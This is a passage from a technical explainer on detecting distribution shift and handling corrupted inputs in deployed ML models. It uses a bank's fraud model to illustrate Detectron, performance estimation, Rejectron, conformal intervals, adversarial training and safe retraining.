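2. Remove the records on which the new classifier disagrees with the model, and train another on the rest. Stop after five classifiers.
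3. Calculate the share of the batch on which at least one classifier disagreed.
4. Repeat the procedure on 100 batches of the same size from the original distribution. Raise an alarm if the new batch's share is higher than in 95% of them.

A second version measures how uncertain the combined predictions are instead of counting disagreements. The table shows the share of batches in which this version detected the shift, alongside the share for tests on the model's outputs, the approach that did best in *Failing Loudly*.

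| Shift | Detectron, 10 records | Output tests, 10 records | Detectron, 50 records | Output tests, 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 97% | 16% | 100% | 87% |
| Heart patients from other health systems | 45% | 13% | 100% | 46% |
| A new version of CIFAR-10 | 35% | 7% | 92% | 12% |

All three shifts lowered the model's accuracy, so these results don't establish that Detectron ignores harmless shifts. Detectron also tests for harm without estimating recall or accuracy, although the disagreement rate tends to rise with the share of misclassified records. Small batches are sufficient only because the shift affects the whole batch. If 1% of payments are corrupted, a batch of 50 contains no corrupted payments about 60% of the time.

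### The failed join in the churn model

Leest and colleagues compared weighting and transport on a model that predicts which subscribers to a music streaming service will not renew (churn). One of its features is each user's recent listening activity, which the pipeline obtains by matching users to their listening events. If the match fails, the pipeline records the activity as zero.

They simulated three scenarios. To simulate a change in behaviour, they increased the share of users with low activity. To simulate a failed join, they set activity to zero for a random half of the users. The third scenario combined the two. They then estimated the model's F1 score without the new labels and compared the estimate with the true score. The table shows the mean absolute error over 30 repetitions.

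| Scenario | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only when its assumption held. An error of 0.41 makes an F1 estimate useless. When both changes were present, the best estimate came from assuming no change, perhaps because the two moved the score in opposite directions.

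Importance weighting fails after a bad join, as an invented example shows. Of 10,000 users, 500 are really inactive, and 40% of them leave, compared with 5% of active users. The failed join sets recorded activity to zero for half of the 9,500 active users, so the data show 5,250 inactive users, of whom about 440 will leave. Importance weighting assumes that zero activity means what it meant before, so it predicts that 40% of the 5,250, or 2,100, will leave. Transport makes the opposite mistake when behaviour really changes, because it gives newly inactive users the labels of active ones.

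### Reproducing the fault on labelled data

The remedy that Leest and colleagues propose is to find out what went wrong in the pipeline and do the same thing to data with known labels. For the failed join, the steps are:

1. Record for each production user whether the join succeeded, and calculate the failure rate.
2. Make joins fail at the same rate in the labelled reference data, and set activity to zero for the affected users.
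3. Weight the reference users to match the production population, using only fields that the fault did not touch.
4. Run the model on the altered records and score its predictions against the labels.

To estimate the benefit of a repair, engineers repeat the calculation without that fault and compare the two scores.

The researchers tested this with missing values, stale data and changed conversions. They used twelve datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data with population shifts, and separate data on churn, taxi trips and loan defaults. The table shows the average error of the estimated F1 score, in percentage points, for some of these faults.

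| Data and fault | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Fault reproduced, then weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift, missing values | 4.8 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
| Churn, missing values | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Churn, stale activity data | 11.4 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| Loan defaults, missing values | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The combined method was usually the best, but an error of 7 or 8 points on churn is still large. For F1 on the loan data, assuming no change worked better.

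A simulated twelve-week case, in which labels took 37 days to arrive, suggests that the method may be more useful for choosing repairs. In week 6, a join failed for many users, but repairing it would have helped little, and the largest gain came from correcting a faulty table of payment types. In week 9, the method correctly identified an error in monetary units as the most valuable repair. Without the weighting step, the same repair seemed slightly harmful. In week 12, refreshing the stale activity data would have lowered F1.

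The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the churn rate nearly doubled. None of the simulated faults caused the fall, and the researchers did not establish what did. Weighting on unaffected fields reproduces only the population changes that appear in those fields.

All of this requires a pipeline that records whether each join succeeded, how old each table was and which software version calculated each value. To reproduce a changed conversion, engineers also need the raw value alongside the converted one. Many feature stores, the systems that supply models with their inputs, already keep some of this information. The experiments used simulated faults and mostly assumed that engineers had identified every one. When four faults occurred together, identifying one was enough to beat ordinary importance weighting on average, and identifying more reduced the error further.

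The bank already has most of the data it needs to estimate the damage from the cents fault. If 1% of the amounts in the bank's logs arrived in cents, it can multiply a random 1% of its labelled amounts by 100 and run the model on the altered data. This is the earlier stress test with a measured rate instead of a guess.

### Why attacks defeat these estimates

An attacker can disrupt importance weighting by submitting inputs unlike any in the reference data. The density ratio is then undefined, as Białek and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, the estimate omits those inputs because no reference record can be weighted to represent them. A high estimated recall may therefore apply only to the traffic that resembles the reference data.

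Familiar inputs can be just as misleading. In the earlier example, fraudsters moved 15 frauds from the band between €500 and €550, which held 100 payments, to the band between €450 and €500, which held 200. Suppose the model used to catch all 20 frauds in the upper band and neither of the 2 in the lower one. It now misses the 15 that moved, and recall falls from 80% to 50%. Importance weighting registers only that the upper band has shrunk to 85 payments and the lower one has grown to 215. It gives them weights of 0.85 and 1.075, and estimates

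(20 + 0.85 × 20) ÷ (28 + 0.85 × 20 + 1.075 × 2) = 78%,

where 28 is the number of frauds outside the two bands, of which the model catches 20. The estimate attributes almost none of the extra payments in the lower band to fraud, because such payments used to be honest.

Confidence-based estimates fail for the same reason. If the model gives each of the 15 lowered payments a 1% chance of fraud, together they add only 0.15 to the expected number of missed frauds. Solozobov notes that such estimates typically overstate performance when p(y|x) changes. Detectron is also likely to miss this attack, because its classifiers must correctly label the many legitimate payments in the lower band.

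Attackers can also target the confidence scores. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) altered each colour value in ImageNet photographs by at most 2 steps on a 255-step scale, without changing any of the model's predicted classes. Accuracy therefore stayed the same, but the calibration error rose from 3.7% to 47.2%. A company that estimates accuracy from confidence could take a sound model out of service after such an attack, and Emde and colleagues suggest this may be the attacker's aim. Training the model to resist attacks reduced the problem but did not remove it.

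These attacks don't require access to the model's parameters. Obadinma (2024) found in *Calibration Attacks* that a small number of queries could seriously distort a model's confidence, and that existing defences and recalibration methods had significant limitations.

A second model can provide a partly independent check. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the monitored model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model and measures how often the monitored model agrees with the combined prediction. This should help when only one of the two models is wrong. But an attack that fools one model can also fool another, as the earlier tests on loan data showed, and a second fraud model trained on the same old labels would also classify the lowered payments as honest.

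### Choosing a small sample to label

When no assumption about the shift is safe, the bank has to obtain some labels quickly. It could message cardholders to ask whether they made a payment, and have investigators follow up on unclear answers. Choosing payments only at random would be inefficient, because the model normally misses just 10 frauds among the 9,900 payments it does not flag. At that rate, 200 random checks a day would find a missed fraud only about one day in five.

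Checks should concentrate on payments that are likely to reveal errors, such as near-copies, sudden clusters at one merchant and payments just below the model's alert threshold. Detectron can help find others. When Ginsberg and colleagues removed the images on which Detectron's classifiers disagreed with the model, the model's accuracy on the remaining images rose, so its error rate was higher on the removed ones.

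A targeted sample on its own would exaggerate the damage, so the bank needs to record each payment's chance of selection. Suppose it classes 400 of the unflagged payments as suspicious and checks a random half of them. If it finds 10 frauds, it counts each one twice and estimates that this group contains 20 missed frauds. If the model still catches 40 frauds a day, its recall is probably no higher than about 67%.

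The other 9,500 payments need some random checks too, because a new attack may not look suspicious. Finding no fraud in a random sample of 100 rules out only fraud rates above about 3%, or 285 frauds a day. If the same daily check finds no fraud for 30 days, the limit falls to about 10 a day. A small random sample therefore cannot measure a subtle attack on its first day, but it can detect a large one that every targeted rule has missed.

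The model's predictions for unlabelled records can supplement a small labelled sample. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) combines the two, using the labels mainly to correct the predictions' errors. The method doesn't require good predictions, but it needs the probability that each record received a label, which may be unknown. In the paper's example, people in wealthy areas are more likely to attend medical appointments and so to have a recorded diagnosis. Similarly, cardholders who answer the bank's messages may differ from those who don't.

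In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) propose an estimator of a model's loss that corrects for both covariate shift and outcomes that are missing because of earlier decisions. On hospital records, it came closer to the true loss than methods that corrected for only one of these. It assumes that the recorded features explain which cases received labels. Neither this estimator nor any reweighting of the sample can supply outcomes for a kind of case that never received any. Some missing outcomes can be recovered later, as when a cardholder confirms a payment that the bank refused. But a rejected loan applicant has no repayment record, so a lender would have to approve a few such applicants at random and accept the losses to learn about them.

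## Rejecting, repairing and learning from corrupted inputs

Once the bank suspects that corrupted payments are reaching its model, it can change the data, the prediction or the model. The right choice depends on the cause.

| Cause | Suitable response | Response to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault | Repair the software and correct the stored records | Retraining, which teaches the model the fault |
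| Failed sensor or missing field | Fill in a value and flag it, or widen the prediction interval | Filling in a value without a flag |
| Rare genuine event | Decline to predict and ask a person | Deleting the records as errors |
| Repeated attack | Decline to predict on similar inputs, then retrain on confirmed labels | Retraining before the labels arrive |
| Small, optimised changes | Train the model to resist them | Relying on distance from normal inputs |
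| Lasting change in customers | Reweight the old data or retrain | Rejecting the new customers indefinitely |

### Replacing bad values

Sometimes the bank can recover the true value, for example by dividing amounts in cents by 100. If the true value is lost, the bank can impute it by substituting an estimate such as the median. It can also clip extreme values, moving anything outside a permitted range to the nearest limit.

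Imputation and clipping can both hide useful information. If a fraudulent €500 purchase arrives without its amount and the bank fills in the median of €30, the model scores it as a small purchase. A flag for imputed values helps only if the training data contained such flags. Clipping stops one absurd value from dominating a score but misses wrong values within the permitted range. Attackers can also exploit a default. If the bank replaces a missing merchant category with "other", and the model assigns a low risk to "other", fraudsters have a reason to leave the category out.

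### Declining to predict

A selective classifier consists of an ordinary classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it predicts. It rejects all other inputs, which the bank can then handle in another way, for example by asking the cardholder to confirm the payment. Goldwasser and colleagues judge such a classifier by two rates, where P is the training distribution and Q the production distribution:

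error rate = probability that an input from Q is in S and h misclassifies it

rejection rate = probability that an input from P is not in S

Both rates are necessary, because a classifier that rejects everything never makes an error. Rejections are measured on P because no algorithm is guaranteed to accept most production inputs, since all of them might be unlike the training data. A low rejection rate on P means that the classifier still serves ordinary customers. It also limits the rejection rate in production, which can't exceed the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. If the classifier rejects 1% of normal payments and the distance is 2%, it rejects at most 3% of production payments.

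### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, needs labelled training examples and an unlabelled batch of production inputs. Like Detectron, the later test described in the previous section, it looks for classifiers that fit the training data but disagree about the new inputs:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Among classifiers of the same kind, find the one, c, with the highest value of (share of the production batch that is still accepted and on which c and h disagree) − Λ × (share of the training examples on which they disagree).
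3. If this value is above a chosen limit ε, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h on the inputs that remain.

Λ is normally n + 1, where n is the number of training examples. One disagreement between c and h on the training data then outweighs any possible gain on the production batch, so c must agree with h on every training example.

Suppose a payment is fraudulent exactly when its amount lies in some unknown interval. The bank has ten labelled payments, all honest, of €50, €100, €150, €200, €300, €400, €500, €700, €800 and €900. The classifier h therefore labels every amount honest. The production batch contains payments of €60, €120, €180, €350, €610, €620, €630, €640, €750 and €850. Let ε be 15%.

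The fraud interval could lie in any gap between the labelled amounts. A classifier that labels everything between €500 and €700 as fraud fits the training data as well as h does, but disagrees with h on four of the ten production payments (40%), so Rejectron rejects the whole gap. No other gap contains more than one production payment (10% of the batch), so Rejectron stops and accepts the other six payments as honest. It can be wrong about at most one of them, because the true interval fits inside a single gap.

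If the training data also contained frauds of €550 and €600, the interval would have to include both amounts. Only the gaps from €500 to €550 and from €600 to €700 would be in doubt, and the bank could avoid all errors by rejecting amounts in those gaps.

The example also shows why Rejectron needs the unlabelled production batch. Without it, the bank wouldn't know which gap an attacker was using and would have to reject them all, and nearly every future honest payment falls into one of them. A selective classifier that chooses S from training data alone has the same problem, so an attacker can repeat any error it accepts.

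Rejectron provably leaves few errors because the correct rule agrees with all the training labels and is therefore one of the alternatives it considers. When the algorithm stops, no alternative disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch, so h is wrong on at most that share. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Rejectron never rejects a training example, and Goldwasser and colleagues use this to prove that it rarely rejects new inputs from the same distribution.

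### What Rejectron guarantees

The guarantee depends on the VC dimension d, which measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2, because no interval can include the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. With n training examples and n production inputs, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the rejection rate is at most ε* and the error rate at most 2ε*, where

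ε* = √(8d ln(2n) ÷ n) + 8 ln(16 ÷ δ) ÷ n.

Ignoring the logarithm, this bound shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). For intervals, with 10,000 examples of each kind and a δ of 5%, it guarantees a rejection rate of at most 13% and an error rate of at most 26%. With a million examples of each kind, these limits fall to about 1.5% and 3%.

These limits apply to future inputs from Q. A similar theorem limits both rates to about 7.6% on the batch itself, for the same 10,000 examples. It holds even if an attacker knows the training data, the correct labels and the algorithm, and alters any number of inputs after the bank has trained h. Adding correctly labelled examples to the training data doesn't help the attacker.

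In ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, error shrinks in proportion to d/n. Reducing it to a tenth takes about ten times as much data, but Rejectron needs about a hundred times as much for the same reduction. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for some classes. For those classes, no algorithm can make the sum of the two rates smaller than a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled production inputs.

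*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* gets around this limit by changing the goal. Each rejection has a fixed cost α, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. The algorithm chooses rejections to minimise the worst total cost under any classifier that fits the training data. On average, the cost per input is at most

α × (total variation distance) + 2d log₂(3n) ÷ n.

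If the penalty for a rejection is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the distance is 2% and n is 10,000, then the limit for intervals is 0.8% of the penalty for an error. The improvement is possible because the algorithm doesn't have to limit rejections of ordinary inputs separately.

The bank should expect less than these theorems offer, for two reasons. The theorems assume that the correct label for each input never changes, which fails when fraudsters lower their amounts. Their guarantees are also strongest when some classifier in the class is almost perfect. If the best available classifier has an error rate of η on both distributions, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no algorithm can always keep both rates below √(η/8). A classifier that never flags anything has an error rate of 0.5% on the bank's normal payments. If that were the best available, the limit would be 2.5%, or 250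 payments a day, which is five times the number of frauds.

Rejectron's guarantee is also hard to apply to small attacks. The 20 daily near-copies in the bank's inventory make up 0.2% of payments, so ε must be below 0.2% before the theorem guarantees that Rejectron will reject any of them. To guarantee a rejection rate of 1% at that setting, even the interval rule would need about 4.6 million labelled payments and as many unlabelled ones. In practice, Rejectron may do much better than its guarantee.

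### The test on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues also designed a version called URejectron that needs no labels to choose which inputs to reject. It looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many production inputs. It works with any separately trained classifier, but may reject more inputs than necessary.

They tested a simplified form of it on the mixture of ordinary letters and near-copies described earlier. They trained one classifier on 56,000 examples to recognise letters, and another to distinguish those examples from the 48,000 test letters. The system rejected any letter that the second classifier rated as likely to be test data. With a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on the letters it accepted. It also worked when capital letters replaced the near-copies.

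SelectiveNet chooses S without seeing the test letters. It rejected 21.1% of ordinary letters and 24.0% of the mixture with near-copies. It must therefore have accepted most of the near-copies, which explains its high error rate on that test.

The simplified system is essentially the classifier two-sample test from the section on batches, used to judge single inputs. It worked here because a neural network or random forest can isolate eight tight clusters. A simple linear classifier can't isolate a cluster that is surrounded by training examples, which is why the theory requires the search for disagreement.

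The bank can't hold every payment until a batch is complete. It could run the algorithm each night on the day's payments and apply the resulting S the next day. That would be too late to stop the first fraud of a campaign, but could stop later copies of it.

### Iterative Chow Filtering

Rejectron repeatedly has to find the classifier with the fewest errors on an artificially labelled dataset, which can take an impractical amount of computation even for simple classes of classifiers. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* gave the first efficient algorithms for several classes, provided that the training inputs follow a standard distribution such as the normal distribution. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extends this to more classes.

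Their method requires that two simple polynomials can enclose the correct rule f, one never above it and the other never below it. The average gap between the polynomials must be small on the training distribution. The earlier algorithm required the average squared gap to be small, which is harder to achieve because squaring gives large gaps more weight. The new method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled data.
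2. Consider separately the inputs that h labels 1 and those that it labels 0. In each group, look for a polynomial that is small on average over the training inputs but large over the accepted production inputs.
3. Find a threshold for the polynomial's size that the production inputs exceed at least R times as often as the training inputs do.
4. Reject every input in that group above the threshold, and repeat until no such polynomial remains.

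In each round, the share of production inputs removed is at least R times the share removed from the training distribution P, so the final rejection rate on P is at most about 1/R. A larger R lowers that rate but weakens the limit on errors. If some classifier in the class is always right, the error rate on accepted production inputs is at most about R times h's error rate in training. With an R of 50, the bank would reject no more than about 2% of normal payments, but a 0.1% error rate in training could become 5% on the production payments it accepts.

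The "Chow" in the name refers to averages of h multiplied by products of input features. An earlier method accepted a batch only if these averages were nearly equal in training and production. That is too strict for choosing individual inputs. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, production inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and h labels everything from 0 upwards as 1. The average of h is one half in training and 1 in production, although every production input lies within the training range. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore reject inputs only when they make an average much larger than in training, and the doubling in this example is not enough.

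The improvement is largest for rules made of alternatives, such as "abroad and at night, or a new merchant and a large amount". For s alternatives and m yes-or-no features, the earlier running time grew roughly as m to the power √s, while the new one grows as m to a power proportional to (log s)². The improvement matters mostly for theory, because with the unknown constants set to one and logarithms to base 2, the new power is smaller only when the rule has more than 65,536 alternatives.

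The proof also requires that polynomials of the training inputs rarely take extreme values. Normally distributed data and independent yes-or-no features meet this requirement, but payment amounts may not, because a few of them are very large.

Without an assumption about the training distribution, the problem remains hard. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that any efficient algorithm for rejecting whole batches can be used to build an efficient one for rejecting single inputs. Each rejection by the batch algorithm reveals a difference between production and training data. Their method uses these differences to divide the inputs into regions, and rejects the regions that contain almost only production inputs. Both tasks are therefore hard even for linear classifiers, assuming that a long-standing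 problem in learning theory is as hard as most researchers believe.

Klivans and colleagues also avoid this for linear classifiers by letting the algorithm query the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the production batch. The owner of an image filter could pay people to label invented pictures, but the bank can't find out whether an invented payment would have been fraudulent.

### Who gets rejected

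A rejection can harm an honest customer as much as a wrong prediction can. If a storm strands 200 customers and they all book hotels abroad, their payments are genuine but form the kind of dense cluster that Rejectron is designed to reject. The capital letters that SelectiveNet rejected in the earlier test were also genuine.

The overall rejection rate can hide large differences between groups of customers. Suppose the bank rejects 100 of its 10,000 daily payments, and half of the rejections affect frequent travellers, who make only 200 payments a day. One in four of their payments fails to go through automatically, compared with about one in 200 for everyone else. The bank should therefore measure rejection rates for each group and provide a quick alternative to automatic approval. A text message that the customer can answer in ten seconds does much less harm than a blocked card.

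Goldwasser and colleagues warn that developers may use rejection as an excuse not to collect representative data. Their example is commercial systems that guess gender from a photograph and are highly inaccurate for people with dark skin. They recommend collecting more diverse training data or, in some cases, not using machine learning.

### Widening prediction intervals

When the model predicts a number, the bank can keep the prediction and widen its interval. Conformal prediction scores each labelled calibration example by how badly the prediction fits the outcome, using a measure such as the absolute error. For a 90% interval, it takes the 90th percentile of these scores and includes every outcome whose score is no higher than that.

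Aolaritei and colleagues adjust this for a Lévy-Prokhorov shift, in which most scores change by at most ε and a fraction ρ can change arbitrarily. To include the true outcome with probability 1 − α, they replace the usual limit, Quant(1 − α), with

Quant(1 − α + ρ) + ε.

Suppose the bank forecasts its daily fraud losses. The error was below €2,000 on 90% of past days and below €2,600 on 95%. The bank expects corruption to change the error by any amount on up to 5% of days and by at most €100 on the rest. To keep 90% coverage, it adds €100 to the 95% error of €2,600, so the interval extends €2,700 on either side of the forecast instead of €2,000. With only 400 past days for calibration, this guarantees 89.8% coverage, and a small further adjustment raises the guarantee to 90%.

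The method can also give the worst-case coverage of the unadjusted interval. If 89% of past errors were below €1,900, that interval could contain the true loss on as few as 89% − 5% = 84% of days. If ρ reaches 10%, no finite limit can guarantee 90% coverage, because the arbitrary errors alone could account for all of the permitted 10% of failures.

Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, adding noise to the test images and changing 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the labels. As these corruptions increased, ordinary conformal sets contained the correct label less often, while the adjusted sets still contained it at least 90% of the time. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, sets that reached 90% contained about 7 of the 182 possible classes. However, they found suitable values of ε and ρ using labelled photographs from the new locations,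 which a new deployment wouldn't have.

Unlike the theorems about rejection, this guarantee allows p(y|x) to change, so it covers fraudsters who change their behaviour. But it holds only on average over all inputs. If the bank predicted a set of possible labels for each payment, a 90% guarantee would still hold if the set was wrong for every fraud, because frauds make up only 0.5% of payments. Wider intervals are therefore more useful for daily totals than for individual payments.

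### Training the model to resist corruption

Adversarial training prepares a model for small, deliberate changes by including them in its training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y).

For each batch of examples, a program searches for the changes δ that increase the loss most, then updates the model to reduce the loss on the altered inputs.

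Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, as Bunzel found, but newer methods can reduce the drop. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studies models that identify a location by finding a matching photograph, and measures how often the top match is correct. After three passes through the training data, standard adversarial training had lowered this rate by 9.5 percentage points for one model and 6.9 for another. The table compares standard adversarial training with the paper's new method, ARAFT.

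| | SuperVLAD | BoQ |
|---|---|---|
| ARAFT: best result under attack | 47.3% | 55.3% |
| ARAFT: clean accuracy lost at that point | 4.6 points | 4.7 points |
| Ordinary adversarial training: best result under attack | 56.1% | 58.3% |
| Ordinary adversarial training: clean accuracy lost before it overtakes ARAFT | 14.3 points | 13.0 points |

If adversarial training lowered the bank's accuracy by one percentage point, the bank would misclassify another 100 payments every day, twice the number of frauds. The training would be worth those extra errors only if attacks were frequent and it stopped most of them.

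Adversarial training may not stop attacks that differ from those used in training. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, trained three types of model on data from Lending Club, a lending platform, and attacked only the fields that an applicant can change. Three of their attacks used gradients, and the fourth added extreme random values. Training against one gradient attack also protected the models well against the other two, but gave little protection against the random values. Training against a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection and preserved accuracy on clean data. Because most known attackers rely on trial and error rather than gradients, a bank that uses adversarial training should include crude changes in the mixture.

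Many fraud models are collections of decision trees, and researchers have developed methods for training robust trees. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), two of these methods consistently produced random forests that were more robust than ordinary ones, but they performed poorly on a card fraud dataset.

Robust losses address a different problem, which is wrong outcomes in the training data. The Huber loss is a common example. For an error of size r and a chosen limit k, it is

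r² ÷ 2 if r ≤ k, and k × (r − k ÷ 2) if r > k.

Suppose the bank trains a model to predict how much a customer will spend, and one outcome of €40 is recorded as €4,000. If the model predicts €40, the error is 3,960. Half its square is about 7.8 million, but the Huber loss with a k of 100 is only 391,000. The faulty record therefore adds about a twentieth as much to the total loss and distorts the model much less. The Huber loss doesn't protect the finished model from corrupted inputs. Its protection in training is also limited when the extreme value is in an input rather than the outcome, because a linear model may fit that record closely and leave only a small error.

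### How retraining can make things worse

Retraining is the natural response to a lasting change in customers, but it can teach the model a fault, as described earlier, or let an attacker influence the next model.

An attacker can have this influence without trying to tamper with the training data. For example, 15 frauds a day moved into the band between €450 and €500. If the bank retrains every night and treats each unreported payment as honest, it records at most 2 frauds among the band's 215 payments, compared with 2 among 200 before. The retrained model gives the band a slightly lower fraud risk, which makes the same attack easier the next day.

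Test-time adaptation carries a similar risk and acts faster. The system adjusts the model to each batch of inputs as it arrives, without waiting for labels, often by recalculating the means and standard deviations used to standardise the features. On a normal day, a €500 payment is (500 − 50) ÷ 200 = 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. If the bank recalculated both figures during the cents fault, the same payment would be only (500 − 99.50) ÷ 2,070 = 0.19 standard deviations above the mean. The fault corrupts 1% of payments, but the adaptation would change the standardised values of all of them. Fraudsters could try to produce the same effect with a few very large payments.

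In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested models that learn continuously from network traffic. When they reversed 40% of the training labels, one model's accuracy fell from 90% to 19% and another's from 94% to 29%. Few attackers could reverse so many labels. The results for the other three models are hard to interpret because their accuracy on clean data was 94.2%, apparently the same as always choosing the more common class.

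The proposed defence, which adds examples corrupted in the same way as the attack, gave erratic results. One model scored 11% after training on clean data with this defence, but 91% when the attacker had reversed every label, probably because reversing a reversed label makes it correct again. The study's drift detectors raised more alarms for some models under attack, so a system that retrains whenever it detects drift could retrain on the attacker's data.

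### Safeguards for retraining

The bank can quarantine new records, keeping them out of the training data until they pass its checks. It should hold back records from any source with an unresolved fault, as well as clusters of near-copies and payments that the selective classifier rejected. Someone then has to review these records, because permanently excluding unusual customers would make the next model even less familiar with them. Meta's GATE, described earlier, can help the bank decide when to hold back a whole day of data.

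Waiting for labels reduces the risk that unreported frauds will count as honest payments. If nearly all reports arrive within 60 days, the bank can limit training to payments at least 60 days old. But a tactic that works for 20 days will then be over before the model is trained on it. The bank could add confirmed frauds immediately and wait only for the honest payments, but all the recent training data would then be fraud. Without a correction, the model would overestimate the risk of recent payments.

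Before releasing a new model, the bank should compare it with the current one on a fixed set of labelled payments that automatic updates can't change. If the new model catches noticeably fewer of the frauds in that set, engineers should investigate before releasing it. This check is better at detecting broad damage than targeted attacks. In the example of the lowered amounts, the old model already missed both of the usual frauds between €450 and €500, so a new model that was more lenient in that band would catch just as many frauds in the reference set. The bank needs to add recent confirmed attacks to the set but keep the original part unchanged so that results remain comparable over time.

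Finally, the bank should be able to restore an earlier model quickly. That requires saving the model with the code that calculates its features and a record of its training data. If the corrupted records remain in storage, the next retraining will use them again. The old model will also still have the weakness that attackers were exploiting, so the bank may need a temporary rule, such as asking cardholders to confirm payments in the affected band, until it has enough reliable labels to train a better model.
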